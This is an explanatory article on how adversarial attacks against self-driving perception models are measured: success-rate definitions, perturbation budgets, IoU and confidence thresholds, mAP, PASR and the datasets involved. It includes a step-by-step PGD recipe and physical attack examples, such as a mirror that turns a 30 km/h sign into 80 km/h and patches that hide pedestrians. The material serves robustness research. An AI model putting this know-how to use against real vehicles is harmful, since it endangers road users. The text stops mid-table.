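# Measuring Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Perception: Success Rates, Perturbation Budgets and Transfer

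## What is attacked and what a published result reports

An adversarial attack on a self-driving car's perception deliberately changes what the car's sensors record so that its software misinterprets the data. The change can be a faint alteration of a whole camera image, a printed poster on the road, or a shift of a few laser returns by some centimetres. Researchers run such attacks as tests, mostly on recorded data, to learn how often a model fails and how small a change can make it fail. They usually report an attack success rate, a limit on the size of the change (the perturbation budget) and sometimes a second success rate on a model they didn't use to build the attack.

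These figures are mostly not comparable from one paper to the next. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, call a thorough comparison of existing attacks nearly impossible because papers use different datasets and different measures of the damage and of the size of the perturbation.

### The models under test

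In the driving pipeline that Gupta and Passerone (2026) describe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and LiDAR (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points) record the scene, and software filters, synchronises and sometimes fuses the recordings. Perception models then find and classify what is there, and planning and control act on the result. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of how perception models scale, covers models of up to 500 million parameters and more than 50 million driving examples. Researchers tend to attack older, smaller models. Winter and colleagues name YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, both from 2018 or earlier, as the most frequently attacked detectors.

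The simplest task is 2D object detection, in which the model receives an image and returns a list of boxes. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write each entry as five values, four for the box and one for the class label, and some models add a confidence score. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, an early family of attacks on detectors, describe how YOLOv3 makes this list by producing many candidate boxes, discarding those with low confidence and then dropping near-duplicates. An object can therefore disappear from the output because its score falls from just above the confidence threshold to just below it.

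Traffic sign recognition is a narrower task. The model only has to identify the sign, so an error is a single wrong label. Gupta and Passerone describe a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier labeled it as 80 km/h.

3D detection locates objects in metres around the car. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes labels in which each box takes seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. The input can be a LiDAR scan, camera images or both. LiDAR measures distance directly, whereas a camera-based model has to infer it, often by converting several camera views into one bird's-eye-view map. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) reports a correspondingly larger average position error for cameras, with 74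 cm for the best camera-only entry at the time and 52 cm for a LiDAR detector.

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image or every point of a scan, and outputs no boxes.

### What an adversarial example is

Write $x$ for the clean input, $y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. In the notation of Winter and colleagues, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

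$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, \theta,\, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the rules of the test allow. The altered input $x+\delta$ is the adversarial example. For a targeted attack, one that aims at a particular wrong answer, they subtract the loss for that answer, so that the search moves away from the truth and towards the chosen label.

Everything about the budget is in $\Delta$. The usual choice limits the size of $\delta$ under some norm to at most $\epsilon$, and two norms account for most of the image work:

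$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value of the image. A colour image has three values per pixel. For changes of 3, −4 and 0, the L∞ norm is 4 and the L2 norm is 5.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A nuScenes camera image has 1600 × 900 pixels, each with three color values, for a total of 4.32 million values. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 65. Turning one black square of 20 × 20 pixels white has an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 35. The square is therefore about thirty times as large a change as the shift by L∞, but only roughly half as large by L2.

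Chow and colleagues start with the problem of finding the smallest perturbation that changes the detector's output in the desired way, whereas the maximisation problem is to find the worst outcome within a fixed limit. In their experiments, however, they also fix the limit, at an L∞ norm of 0.031, and search in ten steps. Such a search may not reach the true maximum, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no successful one exists.

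### Kinds of attack

An image-wide perturbation can change every pixel but is normally faint, so a norm describes it reasonably well. A patch changes a small region, usually with no limit on how strongly, so its area serves as the budget. The patch in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) is a 2 × 4 metre poster that looks like a road surface and is meant to make camera-based detectors detect a vehicle that is not there.

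Patches are well suited to physical attacks, in which someone places a real object in the scene and the camera records it in whatever light and at whatever angle it appears. A digital attack edits the recorded data instead. On a real car, this would require access to the data stream inside the vehicle, which is a strong assumption, but as a test of the model it takes little effort to repeat on thousands of images.

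Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must either query the model and observe its output, or compute the attack on a source model and rely on transfer to the target model. Many authors add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, but it is loosely defined. Nguyen and colleagues list an attack called EBAD as black-box, while Winter and colleagues cite it as an example of both black-box and grey-box work.

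An attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image or one universal perturbation for all of them. Chow and colleagues needed eight hours to prepare a universal perturbation for one version of YOLOv3, but applying it then took about a thousandth of a second per image, compared with 0.37 seconds for a perturbation computed for each image. The universal perturbation was much weaker, lowering the detector's score from 72.5 to 20.4 on the 0–100 scale explained below, while the per-image attack lowered it to 0.6.

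For a car, an attack's effect on the detector's output matters most. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) distinguishes object vanishing, where the detector returns no box for a real object; object fabrication, where it returns boxes for objects that do not exist; and object mislabelling, where the boxes stay in place but the labels change. Winter and colleagues add attacks that have no particular aim, that only shift the boxes, or that slow the detector down.

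### How a detector gets its score

Counting a detector's errors requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes measure 10 × 10 pixels and the predicted one is 2 pixels too far to the right, they share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), the official page of the KITTI driving benchmark, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists, so this box would count as an error for a car but as a correct detection for a pedestrian.

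Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. For example, a detector might return five boxes for a scene with four cars, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. If the boxes at 0.80 and 0.60 match no car and the other three each match a different car, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a single threshold by covering all of them. As the threshold falls, recall rises to 0.25 and then 0.50 at a precision of 1, and to 0.75 at a precision of 3/4. Recall never reaches 1 because the fourth car has no box. At each level of recall, Sun and colleagues take the highest precision achieved at that level or above, then compute the area under the resulting curve. Here that gives 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0), or about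 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all object classes.

If a perturbation to this scene removes the two most confident boxes, only one car still has a box and AP falls to 0.125. If another perturbation keeps all five boxes but adds fourteen phantom cars at a confidence of 0.99, recall stays at 3/4, yet AP also falls to 0.125. A car that drives on these outputs would miss traffic in the first case and might brake for cars that aren't there in the second.

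Published mAP figures also don't show which kind of error an attack caused. On the VOC photographs, Chow and colleagues cut a YOLOv3 detector's mAP from 83.4 to 0.3 with a vanishing attack, 1.4 with a fabrication attack and 1.7 with the stronger form of their mislabelling attack. Winter and colleagues therefore also report AP with all classes merged into one, which ignores wrong labels, and the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly.

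mAP is also calculated in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues average over IoU thresholds as well as over classes, while Winter and colleagues note that 0.5 is the usual single threshold. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues use distance instead of IoU, because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error leaves no overlap. They accept a box if its centre lies within a set distance of the true box's centre on the ground, and average over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. mAP makes up half of their nuScenes detection score, and errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes determine the other half.

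The corresponding metric for segmentation is mean IoU, which measures how much the predicted and true regions of each class overlap and averages this over the classes. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), the strongest attack on a LiDAR segmentation model reduced its mean IoU from 64.7 to 34.7.

### The datasets

Most tests of driving perception use one of five public collections:

- KITTI has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images from Karlsruhe with matching LiDAR scans, and cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation* describes separate benchmarks for 2D, 3D and bird's-eye-view boxes.
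- nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR, and its detection task covers ten classes.
- The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds from three US areas, with five LiDARs, five cameras and about 12 million 3D boxes.
- Cityscapes, which Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, introduced for segmentation, covers streets in 50 cities; *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) counts 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images.
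- BDD100K, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, has 100,000 driving videos with labels for ten tasks, in varied places and weather.

Two general photo collections often stand in for them:

- COCO, by Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, has 328,000 images of everyday scenes with 91 types of object.
- PASCAL VOC is older and smaller; the version that Chow and colleagues used has 16,551 training and 4,952 test images.

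Attacks are often tested on general image datasets instead of driving data. Of the twelve recent attacks that Winter and colleagues tabulate, nine used COCO, VOC or a subset of them, and two used driving data. Chow and colleagues mention autonomous driving in their opening lines but test only on VOC and COCO. Such results are evidence about a type of detector, but they don't establish how far the findings apply to the same detector trained on street scenes.

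### One result sentence

Consider an invented but typical claim: "92% success at ε = 8/255 on nuScenes". Real ones look much like it. The headline figure in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) is a 96.55% success rate on nuScenes, with a budget of 20 frustums (narrow wedges of the laser scan) in place of an ε. From the invented claim a reader learns the dataset and can guess that no pixel value moved by more than 8 steps out of 255. A good deal is missing:

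- What counted as a success. On nuScenes alone it has meant a traffic cone's confidence falling below 0.3 in *AdvMTO* (2026), a phantom vehicle near a poster in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, and hard braking by the attacked car in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026).
- 92% of what. The total could be images, objects or attempts, with or without the objects that the model had already missed on the clean input. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) excludes those, on the ground that they inflate the rate.
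- The task, the model and its score on clean data.
- The norm and the unit. In *LiDAR-SHIELD* ε is a distance in centimetres. Even for pixels, some authors apply ε to each step of the search and others to the finished image.
- How much of nuScenes the test covered. The validation set has 6,019 frames with six camera images each, and a paper may use all of it or a sample, and may alter one camera or all six.
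- Which classes the attacker went after, at what distance from the car.
- What the attacker knew and, for a transfer result, which source model the attack came from.
- Whether each image had its own perturbation, and how many steps, restarts or queries the search took.
- Whether the model had a defence, and whether the attack took that defence into account.
- How far the 92% would move with another random seed or another set of scenes.
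- Whether any vehicle, real or simulated, acted on the wrong output.

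## How an attack success rate is computed

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. To compute it, researchers choose whether to count objects, images or video frames, and define what counts as a success for each one. They also decide what to include in the denominator, which mainly means deciding how to treat objects that the detector missed before the attack. Finally, they set the IoU and confidence thresholds above which a box counts as a detection. These choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points even if the attack stays the same.

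### Four rates from one test run

Suppose a researcher tests a hiding attack on 100 images with two objects each. On the clean images, the detector finds both objects in 60 images and one object in the other 40, so it finds 160 of the 200 objects. Under attack, 20 of the 60 images with two detections lose both, 30 lose one and 10 lose neither. Of the 40 images with one detection, 30 lose it. In total, 100 detections disappear and 60 remain.

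| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate | Same rule, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image loses every object detected before | (20 + 30) / 100 | 50% | 0% |
| A detected object disappears | (40 + 30 + 30) / 160 | 62.5% | 0% |
| A true object has no detection | 140 / 200 | 70% | 20% |
| An image loses at least one detected object | (20 + 30 + 30) / 100 | 80% | 0% |

All four numbers describe the run correctly. Only the 70% rule gives a score above zero when nobody attacks, because the detector missed 40 objects on the clean images and the rule counts all 40 as successes. A poor detector therefore makes an attack look strong, which is why the LiDAR robustness study mentioned earlier drops such objects from its count. However, the 70% rule does score every model on the same 200 objects, because it divides by the number of true objects. A rule that divides by clean detections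 scores each model only on the objects it detected without an attack, and for a weak detector these are probably the large, near objects that are hardest to hide.

The gap between the two image-level rates (50% and 80%) grows with the number of objects in each image. If an attack hides each object independently with probability $p$, an image with $n$ objects loses at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and all of them with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.2$ and five pedestrians, these probabilities are 67% and 0.03%. Objects in one image aren't really independent, but the trend is the same, so an image-level rate depends heavily on how many objects the dataset has per image.

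Nguyen and colleagues give DPAttack, a patch attack, as an example of the 50% rule, because an image counts as a success only if the attack suppresses every box in it. They also describe two scores from work on universal perturbations. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object above a set confidence, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it finds per image. In the run above these are 50% and 0.6. Despite the name, both scores fall as the attack gets stronger. The average was 1.6 before the attack, and 0.6 is 37.5% of that, so the average fell by 62.5%, the same figure the 62.5% rule gives.

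### Formulas for hidden, mislabelled and invented objects

The formulas come from *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, which defines a separate rate for each kind of error. Write $\hat{O}(x)$ for the boxes that the detector returns on a clean image $x$, $\hat{O}(x')$ for the boxes on the attacked version, $D$ for the test set and $t$ for the IoU threshold. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For hidden objects:

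$$\text{ASR}_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{no } o' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \text{IoU}(o,o') \ge t\right]}{\sum_{x \in D} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

The 62.5% rule counts an object as hidden if no box on the attacked image overlaps its box from the clean image by at least $t$. The rule needs no human labels, so it works on any driving footage. Without labels, however, the clean boxes include the detector's false alarms, and removing a false alarm counts as a success. The rule also ignores class, so a pedestrian who keeps a box but is now labeled "traffic cone" does not count as hidden.

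For mislabelled objects the denominator stays the same and the test changes:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{mislabelled}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some } o' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \text{IoU}(o,o') \ge t \text{ and class } c^*(o)\right]}{\sum_{x \in D} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

Here $c^*(o)$ is the wrong class the attacker wants the detector to assign to object $o$. In one of the paper's illustrations, the attacker wants stop signs labeled as umbrellas. If the detector labels one as a bird instead, the attack has failed by this formula, although a car would miss the stop sign either way.

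For invented objects the unit switches from the object to the image:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{invented}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[|\hat{O}(x')| > |\hat{O}(x)|\right]$$

An image with one extra box counts as much as an image with a hundred extra boxes. If the attack removes the boxes around two real cars and adds two false ones, the total stays the same, so the image counts as a failure. So even within this paper, a 90% success rate for invented objects would mean something quite different from a 90% success rate for hidden objects.

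Other researchers measure invented objects with a false positive rate, which also has two definitions. Winter and colleagues divide false detections by all detections, so four correct boxes and twelve false ones give 75%. Nguyen and colleagues divide false detections by the sum of false positives and true negatives. A true negative in object detection is a place where the detector correctly put no box, and it is unclear how anyone would count such places.

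*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (Lei, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adopts the formula for hidden objects, with $t = 0.5$, but counts ground-truth objects in the denominator instead of clean detections. That turns the 62.5% rule into the 70% rule. The paper reports 93.68% success against YOLOv3, but readers can't tell from the rate alone how many of those people the detector would have missed anyway. The inequality is also printed the wrong way round. Read literally, it would count a person as hidden if the only box left in the image fits that person well. The mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the code, but anyone who programs the metric from the paper will get meaningless results.

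Their paper usefully splits the success rate by the size of the person in the image. A person is small if they take up less than 0.3 of the image height and large if they take up more than 0.6. Compared with an earlier patch, theirs raised the success rate by 4.18% on small people and 3.89% on medium ones, but by only 2.56% overall. They chose the limits so that the three groups would contain about the same number of people. Street scenes contain many more small, distant pedestrians, so the same patch could keep its rate in each size group but have a different overall rate there.

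### What the thresholds do

Winter and colleagues compare the success rules of three later attacks. For EBAD, which tries to change labels, success means the chosen object has the target label and a box with an IoU above 0.3. For ASC, which hides objects by changing pixels along their outlines, a detection survives if its IoU is above 0.5 and its confidence is above a limit that depends on the detector. ShiftAttack, which moves boxes, succeeds on an object if no correct box remains but there is a misplaced box with the right label.

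If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and under attack the detector returns only a box around the upper 45 pixels, the IoU is 0.45. The pedestrian counts as hidden at a threshold of 0.5 but as detected at 0.3. If the detector returns no box at all, the attack succeeds under ASC's definition but fails under ShiftAttack's.

Raising the IoU threshold increases the success rate of a hiding attack, because fewer of the remaining boxes count as detections, but it lowers the success rate of a mislabelling attack, because the wrongly labelled box has to stay close to the object. EBAD's low threshold of 0.3 therefore makes its mislabelling attacks more likely to count as successes. In a hiding test, the same threshold would make success less likely.

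The confidence threshold also affects the success rate. If an attack lowers a car's confidence score from 0.8 to 0.45, the detector misses the car at a threshold of 0.5 but still reports it at 0.4. When the rate is computed only over objects detected without the attack, the threshold also determines which objects are included. A high threshold includes only those detected with high confidence before the attack.

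### The Practical Attack Success Rate

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that the usual IoU threshold of 0.5 overstates the danger to pedestrians. They show images in which a patch drives mAP almost to zero although every person is still at least partly detected. In some, the detector splits one person into several overlapping boxes, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5. In others, it draws a single box around the upper body. The usual success rate counts the people in both cases as hidden. The researchers argue that it should count neither, because a car would probably still brake for them.

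Their alternative, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), changes the test and the unit together. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their box at all, that is, if the IoU with every predicted box is 0. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

$$\text{PASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some person in image } i \text{ overlaps no predicted box}\right]$$

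where $N$ is the number of images in which the detector finds anyone before the attack. The authors count images because one missed pedestrian can be enough for a collision, however many others the car has seen. By "ground truth" they mean the detector's own output on the clean image, so apart from the overlap test this is the 80% rule. With the dataset's labels in that role, the worked example would give 90%, and 40% before any attack.

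Using PASR instead of the usual success rate changes how the attacks rank. On YOLOv3, averaged over eight datasets, the T-SEA patch scores higher than the DePatch patch on the usual success rate (52.28% to 39.31%) but lower on PASR (36.16% to 39.93%). On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA leaves the second-lowest mAP (53.39) of the fourteen optimised patches compared, which makes it one of the strongest by that measure. But its PASR of 26.03% is the lowest of the fourteen, and a patch of random noise scores 23.07%. T-SEA evidently degrades the boxes this detector draws without making it miss many more people than random noise does.

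Random patches score between 16% and 23% PASR across the eight detectors in that comparison. Any patch covers part of the person, and some people are hard to detect even without one. A PASR of 30% is much less impressive when a random patch scores 23%, and other patch success rates need the same comparison.

PASR is the most stringent criterion, as Cao and colleagues describe it, only when applied to a single person. It is lenient for a whole image, because hiding one person is enough to count as a success. On INRIA, a collection of everyday photos of people, the patch they made with YOLOv3 has a PASR of 27.23% and an ordinary success rate of 60.45%. On the driving images of BDD100K, the same patch has a higher PASR (67.66%) than ordinary success rate (63.84%). This reversal would occur if the driving images had more people per image, or if they showed small, distant people whose boxes vanish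 completely instead of shrinking.

PASR also has gaps as a measure of danger. It counts a pedestrian on a distant pavement as much as one directly in front of the car. If the detector misses someone in a crowd but a neighbour's box touches that person's box, the attack counts as a failure. The paper supports its zero-tolerance rule by citing the US standard on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS No. 127. But the sentence it quotes about a 100% pass rate comes from a test-equipment firm's website, and a pass mark for set braking tests doesn't directly support a rule about every pedestrian in a photograph.

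For video, they instead measure the longest unbroken stretch of frames without a detection. They drove at about 7 km/h towards a person wearing a printed patch and filmed the approach at 30 frames per second. With their own patch, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. With three other patches, the longest stretch was between 5 and 12 frames. The test is small, but the measure has a clear advantage over the share of frames missed, because the car would still detect the person often if the 69 missed frames were scattered over the whole approach. Road tests can go further and count a whole drive as one attempt.

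### A success rate and a fall in mAP

The success rate and the fall in mAP can differ completely for the same attack. The five boxes in the earlier example of average precision had confidences from 0.60 to 0.95. If an attack halves these confidences, AP stays at 0.69 as long as the evaluation keeps low-scoring boxes, because AP depends only on the order of the boxes. But a car that ignores boxes below 0.5 now detects nothing, so the success rate for hiding objects at that threshold is 100%. Cao and colleagues show images of the reverse case, in which mAP collapses but every person still has a box.

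mAP does pick up damage that a success rate leaves out, such as the phantom cars in the same earlier example. The rate for hidden objects has no term for phantoms: if an attack hides one car and invents fifty, the rate is the same as if it had only hidden the car. mAP also covers classes that the attacker didn't aim at. Unlike mAP, though, a success rate is tied to one kind of error.

A percentage fall in mAP also has a denominator, which for Winter and colleagues is the clean score. For example, they report that EBAD lowers YOLOv3's mAP by 74.5% from a clean score of 75.8. That leaves an mAP of about 19, so another author could describe the same result as a drop of 56.5 points.

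### Separate scores for finding and labelling

The two extra scores that Winter and colleagues report alongside mAP apply to any attack on a detector. $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, the average precision with all classes merged, measures how well the detector finds objects. The Classification Success Ratio (CSR) is

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

where $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects. For each true object, one takes the most confident box with an IoU above 0.5 and checks its label. If the label is right, the object adds one to $TP_c$ for its class $c$.

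The two scores separate some attacks well. On YOLOv3, EBAD lowers CSR by 51.0% of its clean value and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by only 19.5%, as one would expect from an attack that changes labels and leaves boxes where they are. OSFD, which is not designed to cause a particular kind of error, lowers CSR by 70.2% from a clean score of 85.8, and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by 93.5% from 79.6. The detector therefore still finds and correctly labels about a quarter of all objects under OSFD, yet $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ is down to about 5. Average precision can fall that far below recall only if false boxes rank above many of the correct ones, which neither score would show alone.

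CSR falls when an attack makes the detector miss objects, although Winter and colleagues present it as independent of localisation failures. A missed object stays in $N_{GT}$ but drops out of $TP_c$. In the run of 100 images above, if every remaining box keeps its correct label, CSR still falls from 160/200 to 60/200, a relative drop of 62.5%. Dividing by the number of objects the detector still finds would isolate the labelling errors, and the score would be 100% before and after the attack.

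False boxes with low confidence hardly affect $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, even in large numbers, because they rank below the real ones. PhantomSponges tries to add as many false boxes as possible while keeping the real detections, and it lowers $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ on YOLOv3 by only 10.1%. The original PhantomSponges paper reports the number of boxes the attack creates and the detector's running time, which fit the attack's aim much better.

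### Pixel-level scores

In segmentation the unit is the pixel, or the point in a LiDAR scan. Mean IoU averages the following value over all classes $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ now counts the pixels of class $c$ with the right label, $FP_c$ the pixels that wrongly have label $c$, and $FN_c$ the pixels of class $c$ with some other label. Pixel accuracy is simpler: the share of all pixels with the right label. A success rate can be the share of pixels whose label the attack makes wrong or, for a targeted attack, the share that take the label the attacker wants.

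The choice of denominator matters even more for segmentation than for boxes. For example, a model might perfectly segment an image of a million pixels and ten classes, in which the only pedestrian fills 2,000 pixels and the road fills 400,000. If an attack relabels the whole pedestrian as road, its success rate is 0.2% when measured over all pixels and 100% when measured over the pedestrian's pixels. Pixel accuracy falls from 100% to 99.8%. Mean IoU falls from 100% to about 90%, because the IoU of the pedestrian class drops to 0% and that of the road to 99.5%.

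Mean IoU gives small classes the same weight as large ones, so it is more sensitive than pixel accuracy to a missed pedestrian. Because it is still an average, the 30-point fall in *LiDAR-SHIELD* could come from moderate damage to every class or from the near-total loss of several. Whether pedestrians are among the lost classes matters a good deal for driving safety.

### One definition or several

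Some of this variety is justified. An attack that swaps labels but leaves every box in place would score zero under the formula for hidden objects, and an attack that only shifts boxes may need a rule like ShiftAttack's to be recorded as a shift. A single definition broad enough to cover all of these attacks would come close to "the output changed", which is too weak to be of much use.

The argument for one common definition is that it would make results comparable. Winter and colleagues find that comparability missing, and Nguyen and colleagues list custom metrics among the obstacles to it. Incentives are also a problem when one paper introduces both an attack and the metric for it. Cao and colleagues train their patch to suppress only the largest person in each image, because hiding one person is enough under PASR. Their patch also beats T-SEA in most comparisons on mAP and the ordinary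 success rate, so its lead doesn't depend on the new metric, but readers can know this only because the paper reports those older scores too.

The good reasons for variety mostly concern the test for success and don't extend to the denominator. Objects that the detector missed on clean images raise the same question whether an attack hides objects or relabels them, and leaving them out while stating how many there were seems the better default. The IoU threshold is a similar case, since an author can compute the rate at 0, 0.3 and 0.5 from one set of saved outputs. In the worked example, seven counts (60 and 40 clean images, then 20, 30 and 10, then 30 and 10 under attack) are enough to compute all four success rates and the sampling error. An author who prefers one of the four rules can publish these counts as well with almost no extra work.

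## Camera images altered within a fixed budget

In the simplest white-box test, researchers take recorded camera images, use the model's gradients to compute a faint change to every pixel, and measure how far the model's score falls. Two tests with the same budget ε often differ in strictness, because the actual change also depends on the pixel scale, the step size and any processing between the attack and the model.

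### One test, step by step

Most of these tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in small steps and pulls back any pixel that has moved too far. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, use a limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. On a scale from 0 to 255, a run with these settings goes as follows:

1. Change every colour value of the clean image by a random amount between −8 and +8.
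2. Run the model on the altered image, compute the loss, and work out for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than 8 away from the clean image. This is the projection.
5. Cut off anything below 0 or above 255.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times, then score the model on the final image.

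Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta_k,\, \theta,\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose a colour value of 100 starts at 105 and keeps moving up. It goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A value of 252 can only rise to 255, so very bright and very dark pixels have less room than ε suggests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a single step of size ε.

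The choice of loss matters as much as the budget. Jayasundara and colleagues attack DETR, a detector that uses attention weights to determine how much each part of the image influences each other part. Their loss measures how far these weights are from a scrambled version, without using the detector's output, and the attack moves each pixel value in the direction that lowers this loss. This cuts DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97. With the same ε and number of steps, the earlier AFOG attack leaves 4.1. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, introduced AFOG, which attacks the predicted boxes and labels and learns where in the image to concentrate the change.

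A small step size can prevent an attack from using its full budget, ε. Ten steps of 2 levels can move a value from −8 to +8. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, set ε to 5 and the step size to 0.1, and vary the number of steps from 1 to 50. After ten steps, no value can have moved more than 1 from its noisy starting point. They describe the number of steps as the severity of the attack, but with steps this small, it also determines how much of the budget the attack can use.

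They also try AutoPGD, a variant that adapts its step size, and note that it does severe damage in only ten steps. Its initial step is 0.2ε, or 1.0, ten times the ordinary step, so some of its advantage may come from this larger initial step.

### Rounding and resizing

The search works with decimal numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Saving the attacked image rounds the perturbation, and any change smaller than half a level disappears. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) define their images on the 0–255 scale and test values of ε from 0.1 to 8. At 0.1, ten steps of PGD lower the mAP of BEVFormer, a camera-based 3D detector, from 37.0 to 15.7. Saving a recorded camera frame with that perturbation would restore the clean image exactly. The result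 shows how sensitive the model is, but an attacker could exploit it only by writing decimals straight into the model's input.

Resizing can undo much larger changes. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG against DETR on photographs from VOC2007, with a limit of 30 levels out of 255. AFOG resizes each image before attacking it, and DETR's mAP on the attacked images at that size was 13.23. When they resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56, compared with 80.3 on clean images. Resizing them back removed about four fifths of the damage. Resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, so a change of +30 next to one of −30 largely cancels out.

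The lower score applies to an attacker who can alter the image inside the software, after resizing. The higher one is closer to what would happen if the attacker altered the camera's file. Winter and colleagues left AFOG out of their main comparison because it was so fragile, which makes sense for a benchmark concerned with transfer. DETR may still be vulnerable behind a resizing step, because an attacker who included the resizing in the gradient computation might find a perturbation that survives it.

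### The meaning of ε in four attacks

For their main comparison, Winter and colleagues ran COCO-trained detectors on the VOC2007 test set, which contains everyday photographs, not driving data. They included only digital attacks that can change the whole image and have public code. This excluded physical attacks, as well as patch attacks, whose budget is an area. They kept each attack's original settings, apart from adding some values of ε for EBAD and CAA, and then measured how much the attacked images actually differed from the clean ones.

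Besides the L∞ and L2 norms, they used two perceptual measures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and structure in small areas of the original and altered images. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between its internal activations, with 0 meaning no difference. Earlier research found that such distances match human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The table gives averages for images with pixel values from 0 to 255.

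| Attack | ε in the settings | Measured L∞ | Measured L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD, computed on YOLOv3 | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

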